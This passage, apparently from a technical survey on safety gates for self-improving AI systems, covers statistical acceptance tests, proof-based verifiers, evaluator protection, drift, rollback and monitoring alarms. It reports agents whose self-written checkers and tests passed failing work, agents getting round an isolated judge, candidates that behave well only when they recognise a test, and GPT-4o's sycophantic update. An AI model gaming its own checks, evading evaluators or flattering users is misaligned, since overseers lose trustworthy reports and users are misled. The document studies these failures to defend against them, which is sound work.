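where τ is the gain that the gate requires on failed tasks, Z is now the measured failure rate, and the three ε terms are error allowances. If the probabilities that the allowances fail add up to at most B over the run, then with probability at least 1 − B the total improvement is at least the sum of the G_k for the accepted changes. The proof uses the union bound, so it works even though each candidate depends on earlier results.

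With a failure rate of 30%, τ = 0.06, δ = 0.05 and allowances of 0.01, each accepted change guarantees a gain of 0.74 percentage points. The guaranteed gain, G_k, shrinks as the agent improves, because it has more successful tasks to protect. Once the failure rate falls below about 18%, G_k is no longer positive, and the designer has to demand a larger gain from fewer failures, restrict the allowed change or measure more precisely.

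The theorem assumes that the language model and the scoring of each task stay fixed, and that the agent's changes do not affect which tasks users bring. The tester also needs new reference data after each acceptance, partly because the old data was used in choosing the new incumbent. Even then, the theorem does not guarantee that at least one change will be accepted. Cai and colleagues construct an example in which a successful first update leaves the agent unable to propose another change that qualifies.

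In practice, a run can also stall because the gate has too little evidence to recognise good candidates. In an experiment on DS-1000, a set of data science programming problems, Cai and colleagues used three methods to generate a total of 288 modifications to an agent's harness. They retested the modifications on tasks that the gate had not used. Depending on the method, between 26% and 39% appeared to meet the target, but the gate accepted only two based on its 48 tasks. One rejected candidate gained at least 5.6 points on the retest tasks, with 95% confidence.

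### Replacing the test with a proof

A gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe has a false-acceptance rate of zero at every attempt, so the risk of accepting an unsafe change does not accumulate. Scrivens proposes one such gate, the Lipschitz ball verifier, which takes little compute. His example is a neural network that steers a robot past obstacles.

1. Check the current network on a fixed set of routes, and record the closest that the robot comes to any obstacle. Call this margin m.
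2. Find a number L, called a Lipschitz constant, such that changing the network's parameters by a distance d moves the robot's path by at most L × d.
3. Accept a new network only if its parameters are less than m/L from the original ones.

An accepted network moves the path by less than m, so the robot cannot reach an obstacle on any of those routes. The gate needs no simulation, because it only has to measure a distance.

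The proof is only as reliable as the value of L it uses. In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested a network with 240 parameters. He estimated L by trying several hundred small changes and multiplying the highest sensitivity he saw by 2.5. This allowed changes of size up to 0.0073, and all 200 random changes he tried within that limit were safe.

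Scrivens also derived L by mathematical analysis for networks of up to 17,408 parameters, and he calls the zero error rate unconditional only for these networks. At the largest size, the radius allowed by the derived L was less than 1/700 of the radius allowed by the estimated L. But estimates can fail. When he added obstacles around a simulated robot arm and again used estimated constants, the verifier accepted six unsafe networks in 400 checks in one of five runs.

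A system that stays within one small ball soon runs out of improvements. It can go further if the operator runs a full safety check on the best network found so far and draws a new ball around it. With ten such balls, the 240-parameter network improved its performance by 10.4%, though in the run that Scrivens reports in detail, its safety margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050. If the full check can be wrong, the risk accumulates again, with one chance of error per ball instead of one per change.

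### The tests on language models

Scrivens applied the verifier to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. He fine-tuned 147,456 added parameters, then measured the model's perplexity, which is higher when it predicts text worse. It was 16.3, and he defined the model as safe if later changes kept it below twice that value, a margin of about 16.3. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe. Scrivens puts the verifier's power at 35%.

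He proved that a suitable constant exists for models of this type, but he obtained the value he used, 0.168, by estimating it from random changes and multiplying by a safety factor of 5. With that constant, the formula gives a radius of about 97, but he capped the radius at half the size of the parameter vector and so tested only 2.53. Perplexity changed by at most 0.05 inside that ball, so the 50 safe results there were to be expected. They are also consistent with a failure rate of up to 6%. Eight of 100 changes outside the ball were unsafe. If any of those eight lay within 97 of the starting point, the estimated constant was too low.

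The constants he could derive by analysis allow very little movement. He calculated that GPT-2 could take about 3.5 fine-tuning steps before leaving the ball, and that a 7-billion-parameter model could take 2.3.

The companion paper reports a larger test on Qwen2.5-7B, again with an estimated constant. The model went through 200 fine-tuning steps, and Scrivens counted it as safe if it responded safely to ten adversarial prompts. The verifier accepted 158 steps by distance alone, which cut the checking time from about 100 minutes to 21. The other 42 steps needed a full check, and all passed.

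He then repeated the run with 50 prompts. Of the 49 full checks, 20 failed, and the final model scored 0.98 and counted as unsafe. Scrivens says that the verifier's zero error rate does not depend on which prompts define safety. However, a run that starts with a safe model and accepts no unsafe changes cannot end with an unsafe one. In the first run, he had also calculated the radius from a margin of 1.0, the full range of the score, although a drop of 0.02 was enough to make a model unsafe.

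### The comparison with eighteen classifiers

The companion paper's main evidence against ordinary gates comes from eighteen classifiers used to predict whether a changed version of the 240-parameter network was safe. They included simple statistical models and neural networks, and most were trained on 1,000 labelled examples. About 19% of the proposed changes were safe.

None of the classifiers was good at telling safe changes from unsafe ones. One neural network, trained once before the run, accepted 42% of safe changes and 37% of unsafe ones. Another, retrained every 50 steps, rejected every change after step 42. A deeper network classified all of its training examples correctly but did little better than the first network on new examples.

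Scrivens reports that all eighteen failed his two conditions. A classifier with a fixed threshold was certain to fail, because any constant error rate above zero, added up over an unlimited number of steps, gives an infinite total. In another experiment, with artificial data and a separation of 2, the best classifier accepted 86% of safe changes and 18.5% of unsafe ones, and it failed for the same reason. The experiments did not include a gate that kept to a fixed budget by lowering its error rate on a schedule, and a run of a few hundred steps cannot show whether the total over unlimited steps would be finite.

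The classifiers' task was also unusually difficult because they had to judge a network from its parameters without running it. Scrivens compared the verifier with three other gates that did run the candidate. Two of the three made no false acceptances and still accepted some safe changes when they had access to the full safety check. But the full check was much slower, taking 410 milliseconds for the 240-parameter network, compared with 0.01 milliseconds for the verifier's distance measurement.

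In its best result, the verifier accepted all 500 proposed changes without an error, but these were about 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers judged. Since all 500 were safe, a gate that accepted everything would have done equally well. When Scrivens gave the verifier changes as large as those the classifiers judged, it accepted none.

The experiments show that a classifier based only on parameters makes a poor gate, and that very small changes to a safe network are usually safe. They are not evidence that a gate must fail if it tests behaviour with enough data.

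### What a proof leaves out

The theorem in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, described earlier, also applies to gates based on proof, so they can avoid false acceptances only by rejecting some improvements. The theorem's proof builds a program that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. No randomised gate that always reaches a decision can be right at least two-thirds of the time on every pair of programs.

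The ball verifier avoids the contradiction by rejecting everything outside its ball, including all improvements. Fixed limits on testing also avoid it, but only for the score that the gate measures. *The Self-Improvement Problem* constructs a series of updates that each raise that score and lower the true one. For example, if the gate tests an agent for ten minutes per task, the agent could get better at short tasks and worse at hour-long tasks with every update.

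A proof also covers only the property somebody wrote down. The GPT-2 verifier would accept a change that made the model willing to help with a crime if the change was small and the model still predicted ordinary text well. For the robot, a proof about one set of routes does not cover a new one.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes gates that prove several properties of an agent's software. A program searches every state of a simplified model of the software for violations of stated rules, such as a ban on bypassing the safety controls. The developers also run the search on deliberately broken models to show that it can find violations. The core rules on safe action held through six further releases, but in that time the developers had to add six new families of rules, for areas such as the agent's memory, running many agents at once and the self-improvement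 loop itself. Before the memory rules existed, a harmful change to the agent's memory could have passed every proof.

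## Keeping the assumptions behind the guarantee true

A statistical bound holds only while its assumptions are true. Careless reuse of test data can break one of them, as described earlier. The table lists the other assumptions that the guarantees above share. The evaluator is whatever marks the results, such as a test program, a judging model or a person.

| Assumption | How it breaks | How the break shows | What can be done |
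|---|---|---|---|
| The system cannot alter its own test | It rewrites the evaluator or changes what the evaluator sees | The gate's scores rise while independent checks find no gain | Keep the evaluator, test data and budget records out of its reach |
| The evaluator marks both versions equally well | New kinds of failure get past it | It disagrees with people or physical measurements | Retest it on examples with known outcomes |
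| The tested version is the one that goes into use | Files or settings change after the test | The files no longer match | Compare them before installing |
| Test tasks resemble the work | Users, tools or equipment change, sometimes because of the system | Scores on recent tasks fall | Test on current tasks and allow for drift |
| The candidate behaves in the test as it does in use | It recognises the test | Its behaviour differs on similar tasks | Make tests resemble use as closely as possible |
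| The score reflects the harm of concern | A disaster counts as one ordinary failure | Serious incidents occur despite a high average | Test for that harm separately |

### Keeping the evaluator out of the system's reach

Wu and colleagues divide a self-modifying system into two parts. The first is the model, training procedure or task code, which can change. The second is a protected verification layer, which no candidate may bypass or rewrite. This layer contains the evaluator, the access to test data, the code for the statistical test and the record of the error budget. The run-level guarantee assumes that the layer works as declared. If the system could edit the budget record, for instance, it could reset the count of attempts.

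A change to the protected layer needs a separate argument that the new test is valid, because passing the old test is not enough to justify replacing it. The error budget also has to carry over to the new test. The theorem therefore does not cover an agent that can freely rewrite its own test.

The layer must also install exactly what it tested. In their image-classifier run, Wu and colleagues computed a hash, or digital fingerprint, from the accepted model's weights and checked that the next round of training started from the same weights. Testing one trained model does not certify the training recipe that produced it, because a second run could produce a worse model. To certify the recipe, a tester has to compare fresh training runs of the old and new recipes.

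In a robotics experiment, a success checker that an agent built and saved for itself was wrong on 91% of the attempts it later passed. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) mentions the case, which comes from *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). In *SEAR*, language models wrote control programs for robots and saved useful skills and notes for later tasks. In one simulated setting, the agent chose its own practice tasks and had no outside judge. In one run, Claude Opus 5 built the checker to judge object placement and calibrated it on 16 episodes. Only three of these were failures, and none of the three involved any movement, so the calibration included no example of an object that moved but ended up in the wrong place.

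The checker then passed 699 attempts. Its verdict also determined when the robot stopped, so in 637 of those attempts the robot never tried another grasp. The agent saved the verdict in its memory as a fact, and every later session inherited it. The run finished with a success rate of 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two runs with the same set-up but without this checker. Identical set-ups often gave very different results in this study, so the checker may not explain the whole gap. But the calibration was clearly too small. Even a checker that caught three out of three typical failures could still miss up to 63% of failures, at 95% confidence.

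In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote programs to play Atari games, wrote tests for those programs, and revised both over ten rounds. With no outside check, GPT-5.5's final programs got perfect scores on the tests it had written for all five games. But in the games themselves, its Pong program scored −21, the worst possible result, and its Seaquest program scored 0, while random play scores about 68.

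Guo and colleagues then added a hidden audit called SEAL. It runs the candidate and the incumbent on fixed game instances that the agent cannot see, and the agent learns only whether the candidate passed. After a clear loss, SEAL restores both the old program and the old tests. The table shows final Breakout scores averaged over six models, with three runs each. A human scores about 30.

| Condition | Average final score |
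|---|---|
| No protection | 9.1 |
| The agent may only make its tests stricter | 7.3 |
| The program must beat a trivial one on the agent's tests | 6.1 |
| SEAL | 21.5 |
| SEAL, but the agent sees the audit scores | 15.4 |

The five models that finished in time averaged 9.6 with a gate based only on the agent's own tests and 9.8 with no gate. The results varied a lot between runs, but SEAL had the highest average for every model, though for one model it tied with the version that revealed the scores. This is good evidence for using a hidden outside audit, but it doesn't put a bound on errors, because SEAL has no significance level. SEAL also accepts any candidate that scores within a set margin of the latest version, which allows bio-creep.

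Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on gates that use only evidence the agent can see. Let D be the total variation distance between the evidence from harmless candidates and the evidence from harmful ones. This is the largest difference in probability that any observable result can have between the two groups. Then

P(accept a harmless candidate) ≤ P(accept a harmful candidate) + D.

If D is 0.2, a gate that accepts 5% of harmful candidates can accept at most 25% of harmless ones. An outside audit helps to the extent that it makes harmful and harmless candidates easier to tell apart.

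Protecting the evaluator's code is not enough if the system controls the evaluator's inputs. Luo and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves its camera so that a slipping grasp is out of view. Barriers also need testing, since Wang, Li and colleagues kept their final judge in a separate container and agents still found ways around it. *Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) also proposes keeping audit records, permissions and the means of restoring old versions separate from ordinary self-modification.

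### When the evaluator falls behind

An evaluator makes mistakes even when nobody has tampered with it, but not all of them threaten the guarantee. Suppose it passes a share w of wrong answers and fails a share r of right ones. A version with true accuracy s then appears to have accuracy w + s(1 − w − r). If both rates are the same for the candidate and the incumbent, and add up to less than 1, the mistakes make a real gain look smaller but don't make it look like a loss. With w = 5% and r = 10%, a true gain of 4 points looks like 3.4, so the gate is less likely to detect the gain, but its error bound still holds.

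The bound fails if the candidate's wrong answers pass more often than the incumbent's. Suppose both versions get 30% of tasks wrong, and the evaluator passes 5% of the incumbent's wrong answers but 10% of the candidate's. The candidate then appears 1.5 points better, and a larger test makes this false gain look more certain.

*Veritas* (2026) compares official test programs with ones that AI agents generated. On Terminal-Bench, an established benchmark, the official tests more often accepted wrong solutions, while the generated tests mainly erred by rejecting correct ones.

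An evaluator can also become less reliable as the system improves, because the remaining failures are harder to detect. Luo and colleagues describe a sensor that checks whether a robot has lifted an object. It works well while the robot mostly misses, but not once the robot lifts reliably and sometimes squeezes too hard. They also cite a simulation in which an agent's changes kept passing their tests over 123 rounds, although the robot never completed the target task.

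They suggest a cycle to keep the evaluator up to date:

1. Hold it fixed during an update.
2. Test it against current outcomes.
3. Revise it if the system's behaviour has shifted.
4. Mark the stored results again with the new version.

For a gate, the last step includes the incumbent's results so that the same evaluator scores both versions. The test in step 2 should include fixed examples of both old and new kinds of failure. An evaluator updated only on examples it selected can keep its blind spots, and one updated only on recent failures can lose the ability to detect older ones.

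A revised evaluator's own decisions also cannot show that it is better. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) points out that accepting more updates does not make an evaluator better. Luo and colleagues describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which replaces an evaluator only if the new one does better on a fixed set of known outcomes. Its coding agent passed 82.1% of 28 unseen tasks, compared with 75% when the evaluator never changed. The difference is two tasks, with one run each, so this is weak evidence that changing the evaluator helps.

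Some gates are faulty from the start. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a platform where a language model scored the diversity of training data before the platform used the data to update another model's weights. The developers had assumed that this gate worked because it always returned a score. When they tested it in 172 settings, with ten runs each, they found that it ignored half of its instructions. Testing a gate on cases with known answers, before the run and at intervals during it, can expose this kind of fault.

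### When the conditions of use change

Even an accurate evaluator gives a misleading result if the test tasks differ from the real work. Wang, Li and colleagues also had agents practise on real robot arms, resetting the scene themselves after each attempt. Practice on most tasks ended after ten successes in a row. Six practice runs reached that point, but only one of the resulting programs succeeded on all ten scenes that a person then set up, and two succeeded on only four of them. The agents rarely gave themselves hard starting positions. When one agent practised pushing a T-shaped block into place, only 10 of its 64 starts required turning the block more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes.

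Simulations can also leave out the passage of time. Luo and colleagues describe an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on a robot benchmark that pauses while the model thinks. The model used an average of 55 minutes of computation for movements lasting 8 to 76 seconds. On a real humanoid robot, thinking took about 90% of each run. On other robots, some trials ended because motors overheated.

Total variation distance can also measure how much the test tasks differ from the tasks in use. If replacing 2% of the test tasks would produce the mix in use, the distance is 0.02. When scores range from 0 to 1, a version's average score can then differ by at most 0.02 between the two mixes. The gap between two versions' averages can change by up to 0.04, because the candidate might score 1 and the current version 0 on every replaced task, with the scores reversed on every new task. A candidate that beats the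 current version by 0.03 in the test could therefore score 0.01 below it in use.

Cai and colleagues correct their guarantee for a whole run by subtracting the accumulated drift in the tasks, measured by this distance, from the guaranteed gains. In the earlier example, each accepted change guaranteed a gain of 0.74 points, so a drift of 0.01 would cancel the gain from one change. They have a separate correction for users who change their requests because of an update. A gate can use it only if the designer can put an upper limit on the size of that reaction before deployment, when nobody has seen it yet.

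Starting a new error budget for each period does not solve the problem either, as Wu and colleagues note. Each period still needs test tasks that represent current use.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) develops a method for medical software that tolerates some change. It limits the average loss over time instead of the chance of a bad approval. The software can also decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty, which makes it possible to try risky approval policies without relying on them completely.

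The method, called L2A, runs several approval policies side by side. One always declines to predict, another approves every update immediately, and others use significance tests or adapt to changing data. All start with the same weight. After each step, L2A uses the correct answers for a new sample of patients to calculate each policy's loss, then multiplies the policy's weight by e^(−λ × loss). It then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. The designer chooses λ, which sets how quickly L2A reduces the weight of a policy that is doing badly.

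The guarantee assumes that each model's average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, will be at most V higher in the next step than it was over the recent past. With a suitable λ and enough data, the expected average loss then stays below the loss from declining plus a chosen margin, whatever updates the developer proposes. For ten policies, a loss from declining of 0.15 and V = 0.30, the limit is about 0.24 over 50 steps and 0.18 over 500, if the monitoring samples are very large. The guarantee alone doesn't justify using L2A, because always declining would give a loss of only 0.15. The reason to use L2A is that it can do much better than its limit when the updates are good.

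In four simulations, a version of L2A with 12 policies matched or beat the best of four simpler policies every time. Repeated significance tests did well with stable data but badly when conditions changed after each approval. Feng also used ten years of intensive-care records to predict deaths in hospital. The loss of a model that never changed rose from 0.08 to 0.10. L2A and repeated significance tests both averaged about 0.08, and approving every update did slightly better at 0.075, so L2A had no advantage over simpler policies on these records. L2A's main benefit is protection against larger changes, but it requires correct answers for a new sample at every step. Its limit applies to an average, so it allows a bad period if better ones make up for it.

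### Evidence that the agent produces itself

Drift is harder to limit when the system itself causes it. Sengupta points out that a self-changing agent can produce the data it learns from, the evaluator that judges it, its own components and the range of changes it considers. Most theorems about learning assume that these come from outside the agent. He calls this the "endogenous-loop failure mode", but adds that the name overstates the problem. When an assumption fails, the theorem no longer guarantees its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true.

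A simple model shows how repeated changes can either settle down or grow without limit. Suppose a system has one setting x, and its users react so that the best setting for the next round is 10 + 0.5x. If the system always moves to the best setting, it goes from 0 to 10, then 15, then 17.5, and settles at 20. If users react more strongly, so that the best setting is 10 + 1.2x, it goes to 10, 22, 36.4 and onward without limit. Sengupta cites a 2020 theorem by Perdomo and colleagues showing that, for certain smooth loss functions, repeated retraining settles down if each change to the system shifts the data by a small enough amount. But stability does not guarantee improvement, because a system can settle at a poor setting.

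Sengupta's architecture, SEA, is designed to keep these shifts small and measurable. It leaves the base model fixed and allows changes only to the harness and to the choice among a few strategy instructions. The agent can write tests to guide its search for a software repair, but a test counts only if the unrepaired program fails it. This rule excludes tests that any program would pass, but a test that meets it can still check for the wrong thing. Separate tests, which the agent does not see, measure the final result.

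Agents that train on their own output can also limit drift by mixing in some real data from outside. In another result that Sengupta cites, the drift accumulated over t rounds is at most a constant times (1 − (1 − q)^t)/q, where q is the share of real data. With 10% real data, this fraction stays below 10 however many rounds there are. As the share of real data approaches zero, the fraction approaches the number of rounds.

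### Candidates that recognise a test

A candidate may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 reports and developers' system cards indicate that models increasingly recognise tests.

Suppose a candidate deletes a user's files in 1% of real tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised nine in ten test runs, at random, it would delete files in 0.1% of test runs, and the gate would need ten times as many runs to catch it. If it recognised the test environment itself, it would never delete files in a test. Running 3 million tasks instead of 300 would then produce a much lower estimate of the failure rate, but the rate in real tasks would still be 1%.

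The extra runs do not help because they all share the same error, as with the earlier blind spot. Later candidates built on the same underlying model will probably share it too, so a gate with a nominal level of 0.01% could accept nearly every harmful candidate of this kind. Guo and colleagues' inequality leads to the same conclusion. A harmful candidate that behaves perfectly in every test produces the same evidence as a harmless one, so D is zero and the gate must accept both equally often.

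A candidate can react only to what it observes, so if the total variation distance between everything it observes in tests and everything it observes in use is d, its failure rates in the two settings differ by at most d. Testers can reduce d by taking tasks from real use and running them with the same tools, permissions and history, but this is unlikely to be enough for rare failures. Confirming a failure rate of about 0.1% would require d to be well below 0.001, and a difference in one observation out of a hundred is already more than ten times too large. Finding the remaining failures requires checking accepted changes in real use.

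### Average scores and rare severe failures

Even if the tests match real use exactly, an average score can hide the most serious harm. Suppose the incumbent fails 300 of 1,000 tasks without causing damage. A candidate fails 280, but in 5 of those it deletes the user's files. If every failure scores zero, the candidate scores 2 percentage points higher, and a gate that accepts it has made no statistical error.

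A designer could count each deletion as 1,000 ordinary failures. The candidate would then have 5,275 failures, compared with 300 for the incumbent. But the formula given earlier for the number of trials requires results between −1 and 1, so the designer would have to divide every result by 1,000. Because the number of trials grows with the inverse square of the gain, detecting an ordinary gain of 2 points at the 5% level would take 45 billion trials instead of 45,000.

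One way to avoid this is to cap large losses, but Wu and colleagues warn that the guarantee then applies to the capped results rather than the actual ones. Suppose a candidate gains 1 unit on each of 99 tasks and loses 100 units on the hundredth, for an average change of −0.01. If the designer caps losses at 1 unit, the average becomes +0.98, and the gate will probably accept this harmful candidate.

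Cai and colleagues' guarantees also concern averages, though their analysis extends to particular groups of tasks, which could include tasks where severe failures are possible.

For a specific harm such as deleting files, a separate safety test of the kind described earlier is usually better, because testers can focus it on tasks where the candidate could cause the harm. Suppose only one task in 100 involves files that the candidate could delete. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean runs on such tasks show that the candidate deletes files in less than about 0.1% of them, or 0.001% of all tasks. Showing the same with ordinary tasks would take about 300,000 clean runs. This works only if the testers know which tasks make the harm possible and how often those tasks occur in real use.

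## Checking accepted changes and undoing them

Some harmful changes will get past any practical gate, and the damage they do depends partly on how long they stay in use. Suppose a gate accepts harmful changes at an average rate r, and people find and remove each one after an average time D. The average number in use at once is then r × D. If the gate accepts 0.05 harmful changes a week and people take an average of ten weeks to find and remove each one, an average of 0.5 are in use at once. If the acceptances are independent, the system contains at least one harmful change about 39% of the time.

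The total number of harmful changes accepted still grows by 2.6 a year, so the chance of having accepted at least one approaches certainty. But the average number in use stays at 0.5 however long the run lasts, and halving the time to detection lowers it as much as halving the gate's error rate. Faster detection therefore lets a designer use a more lenient gate. Suppose the target is an average of at most 0.1 harmful changes in use, and up to 20 harmful candidates arrive each week. The gate's error rate must then be at most 0.05% if detection takes ten weeks, but can be as high as 0.5% if it takes one week. These limits don't have to tighten as the run goes on.

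Harmful changes can take ten weeks to find on average even if some take much longer. If nine in ten are found after two weeks and the other one takes 82 weeks, the average is still ten weeks, but the slow ones make up 82% of the harmful changes in use at any time. If those slow ones are never found, the number of harmful changes in use grows without limit, by about one every four years.

### What removal leaves behind

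Detecting a harmful change early limits losses that build up over time, such as those from lower accuracy. It helps much less when the harm is immediate, such as when a change publishes a password on its first day.

Even ordinary changes have effects that removing them cannot reverse. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* tested three approved edits to the instructions of a simulated airline service agent. Each edit changed the outcome of about 25% of 50 tasks, compared with 8% when the researchers ran the same agent twice. Across the three edits, 20 tasks went from success to failure and 18 went the other way, so the average score barely moved. In a real service, restoring the old instructions would not have helped the customers whose requests had already failed.

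Later changes may also depend on the bad one. If a system accepts five changes a week and somebody finds a fault ten weeks after it was introduced, the system will have added 50 changes since. The gate compared all 50 with versions that contained the fault, and some may be useful only because they work around it. Removing just the bad change leaves a combination that nobody has tested. Restoring the version before it discards all 50 later changes. The team can put those changes through the gate again, but each one then counts as a new attempt.

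### Releasing to a few users first

A staged release, often called a canary release, gives an accepted change to a small share of users before everyone else. Suppose a system handles 100,000 tasks a day, a change causes a serious failure in one task out of 1,000, and each failure is reported three days after it happens. If everyone gets the change at once, it causes about 300 failures before the first report. If 1% of users get it first, it causes only about four, although the first failure takes a day on average to occur instead of a quarter of an hour.

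Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, recommends limiting the candidate's tools, data, running time and spending as well as its number of users. If an agent can alter records or trigger outside actions, it may be safer to have a person approve each action, or to run the candidate in "shadow mode", where its actions have no effect. The operator should set the stopping conditions in advance and decide who has the authority to stop. The candidate must not modify itself during this stage, because the operator would then be observing a version the gate had not tested.

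If a system handles 1,000 tasks a day and goes three days without a serious failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 0.1%. Those three days can't reveal harm that takes months to develop, or harm that nobody is measuring.

### Comparing the current version with the original

A system can get worse even when each change looks good by itself. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let agents write rules for their own behaviour and tested each rule before keeping it. In one run, the agent scored 1.7 percentage points above the unmodified agent in the first quarter of the tasks and 1.6 points below it in the last quarter, while the number of active rules rose from 13 to 70. The evidence is only suggestive, because this was one of five runs with detailed records, and there is about a 10% chance that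 at least one of five would show such a strong trend by luck.

The system retested its whole set of rules, but only on stored cases where something had gone wrong, and it checked for a drop of at least 5 points on a single case. It could not detect a smaller decline spread over other tasks.

Periodically comparing the current version with the original can reveal losses that were too small to detect when each change was accepted. The team keeps the original in working order and runs both versions on tasks that the safety test never uses. Detecting a loss of half a percentage point takes about 5,000 tasks if the two versions get different results on 2% of them (with a 5% significance level and 80% power). After ten such losses, the total is 5 points, and about 500 tasks are enough even if the versions now get different results on 20% of them. Once the system has improved, it can get worse and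 still beat the original, so the team should also compare the current version with a more recent saved one.

How often to compare depends on how reliable the comparison is. If a comparison is run every T weeks and detects a harmful change with probability q each time, the average delay before detection is T × (1/q − 1/2) weeks. A comparison every four weeks that detects the change one time in three gives the ten-week delay in the first example. *SAHOO* (2026) recommends that people review a self-improving system's logs every 10 to 20 cycles, an interval that could be hours or months depending on the system.

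The gate's decisions also must not depend on the reserved tasks. Wu and colleagues froze all seven models from their image-classifier experiment before they opened the final set of 12,804 images, and they used the results only to describe the models. If a team restores an old version because of a comparison on these tasks, the result has influenced the system. Repeated decisions like this gradually turn the reserved tasks into ordinary test data, so the team needs a supply of new ones.

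Eventually the original may no longer run with current tools. Lonkar allows a newer version to replace it as the reference if a separate test shows that the newer version is worse by no more than a set amount. These allowed losses add up. If each of three replacements was allowed to lose 1 point, and the current version may be 2 points below the latest reference, the current version could be 5 points below the original.

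### An alarm for gradual decline

Between comparisons, a team can monitor the system's results in use. The agent's own checks may not be enough. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents write programs with built-in checks for failures, then changed the programs' surroundings so that many of the programs failed. In four of five settings, the checks in programs written by OpenAI's Codex missed between 52% and 89% of the failures. In three of those four settings, a simple outside rule that raised an alarm when successes fell below half their usual number missed only 7% to 9%. These failures came from changes in the environment, but a harmful modification could go unnoticed in the same way.

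A fall of one half is easy to see. For smaller declines, a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) alarm adds up deviations that would look like chance on any one day. Let x_t be the failure rate on day t, μ its normal value and k a small allowance. The sum starts at S_0 = 0, and each day

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ − k).

The alarm sounds when S_t exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k pulls the sum down while the system is working normally. The maximum keeps the sum from going below zero, so a long series of good days cannot hide a later decline.

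Suppose the failure rate is normally 5%, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the team sets k at 0.5 points and h at 5 points. If a bad change raises the failure rate to 6%, the sum grows by half a point a day on average and reaches the threshold in about ten days. The table uses figures from the statistical software company JMP to compare this alarm with one that sounds when a single day's result is more than three standard deviations from normal.

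| Rise in failure rate | Average days to a CUSUM alarm | Average days to a single-day alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 points | 38 | 155 |
| 1 point | 10.4 | 44 |
| 3 points | 2.6 | 2 |

These figures are for alarms that look for changes in both directions. An alarm for increases alone gives about half as many false alarms.

Raising h makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. The tradeoff is easiest to calculate when the alarm checks every task and adds up the logarithm of Wald's likelihood ratio. If the alarm is designed to detect a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10%, each failure adds 0.69 to the sum and each success subtracts 0.054. A threshold of ln γ then guarantees an average of at least γ tasks before a false alarm. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses this classical result to decide when a model can stop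 reasoning. Detecting the rise takes roughly 450 tasks with γ = 10,000 and roughly 560 with γ = 100,000, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about a quarter to the delay.

Unlike a gate with an error budget, a CUSUM alarm will eventually go off by mistake if it runs long enough. This is usually acceptable, because a false alarm leads to an investigation, not a harmful change.

The choice of μ matters more in a system that keeps changing. If the team resets μ after every accepted change, bio-creep can go unnoticed, so at least one alarm should keep the original system's failure rate as its baseline. Harder tasks can also set off the alarm. Running the saved original on a sample of current tasks helps tell the two causes apart, because harder tasks will usually lower its score too.

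*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) suggests several responses to an alarm, including human review, switching to a fallback and suspending one feature. To find the change responsible, the team can test the saved version halfway between the last good one and the current one, then repeat this in whichever half contains the decline. With 50 changes, this takes six comparisons if one change caused the whole decline.

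### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, shows how a fault can pass several kinds of test. People designed the update, so this was not self-modification, but OpenAI did test the new version before replacing the old one. The new version was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

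The update did well on most of OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive response from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

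| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began the release |
| Friday 25 April | The release was complete |
| Sunday 27 April | User feedback and internal monitoring made the problem clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions late that night to reduce it |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

Detection took about three days from the start of the release, and full removal took about five. The rollback could not undo anything users had done on the model's advice.

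The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A gate that tested only the separate changes would have missed this. OpenAI's tests of the combined model also missed it because they measured the wrong things.

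OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B test looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some versions early, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even subtle updates.

The case shows that a fault affecting a very large number of people can pass both offline tests and a small live trial, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If exactly one of the five was bad, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 0.5% to 72%. This assumes that the other four were harmless, but they may have had faults that nobody noticed. The three-day delay is also a poor guide to the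 average delay, because users could easily see this fault and complain about it. The case also does not show that testers' doubts should always block a release, because OpenAI did not report how often testers have similar doubts about good updates.

### What rollback requires

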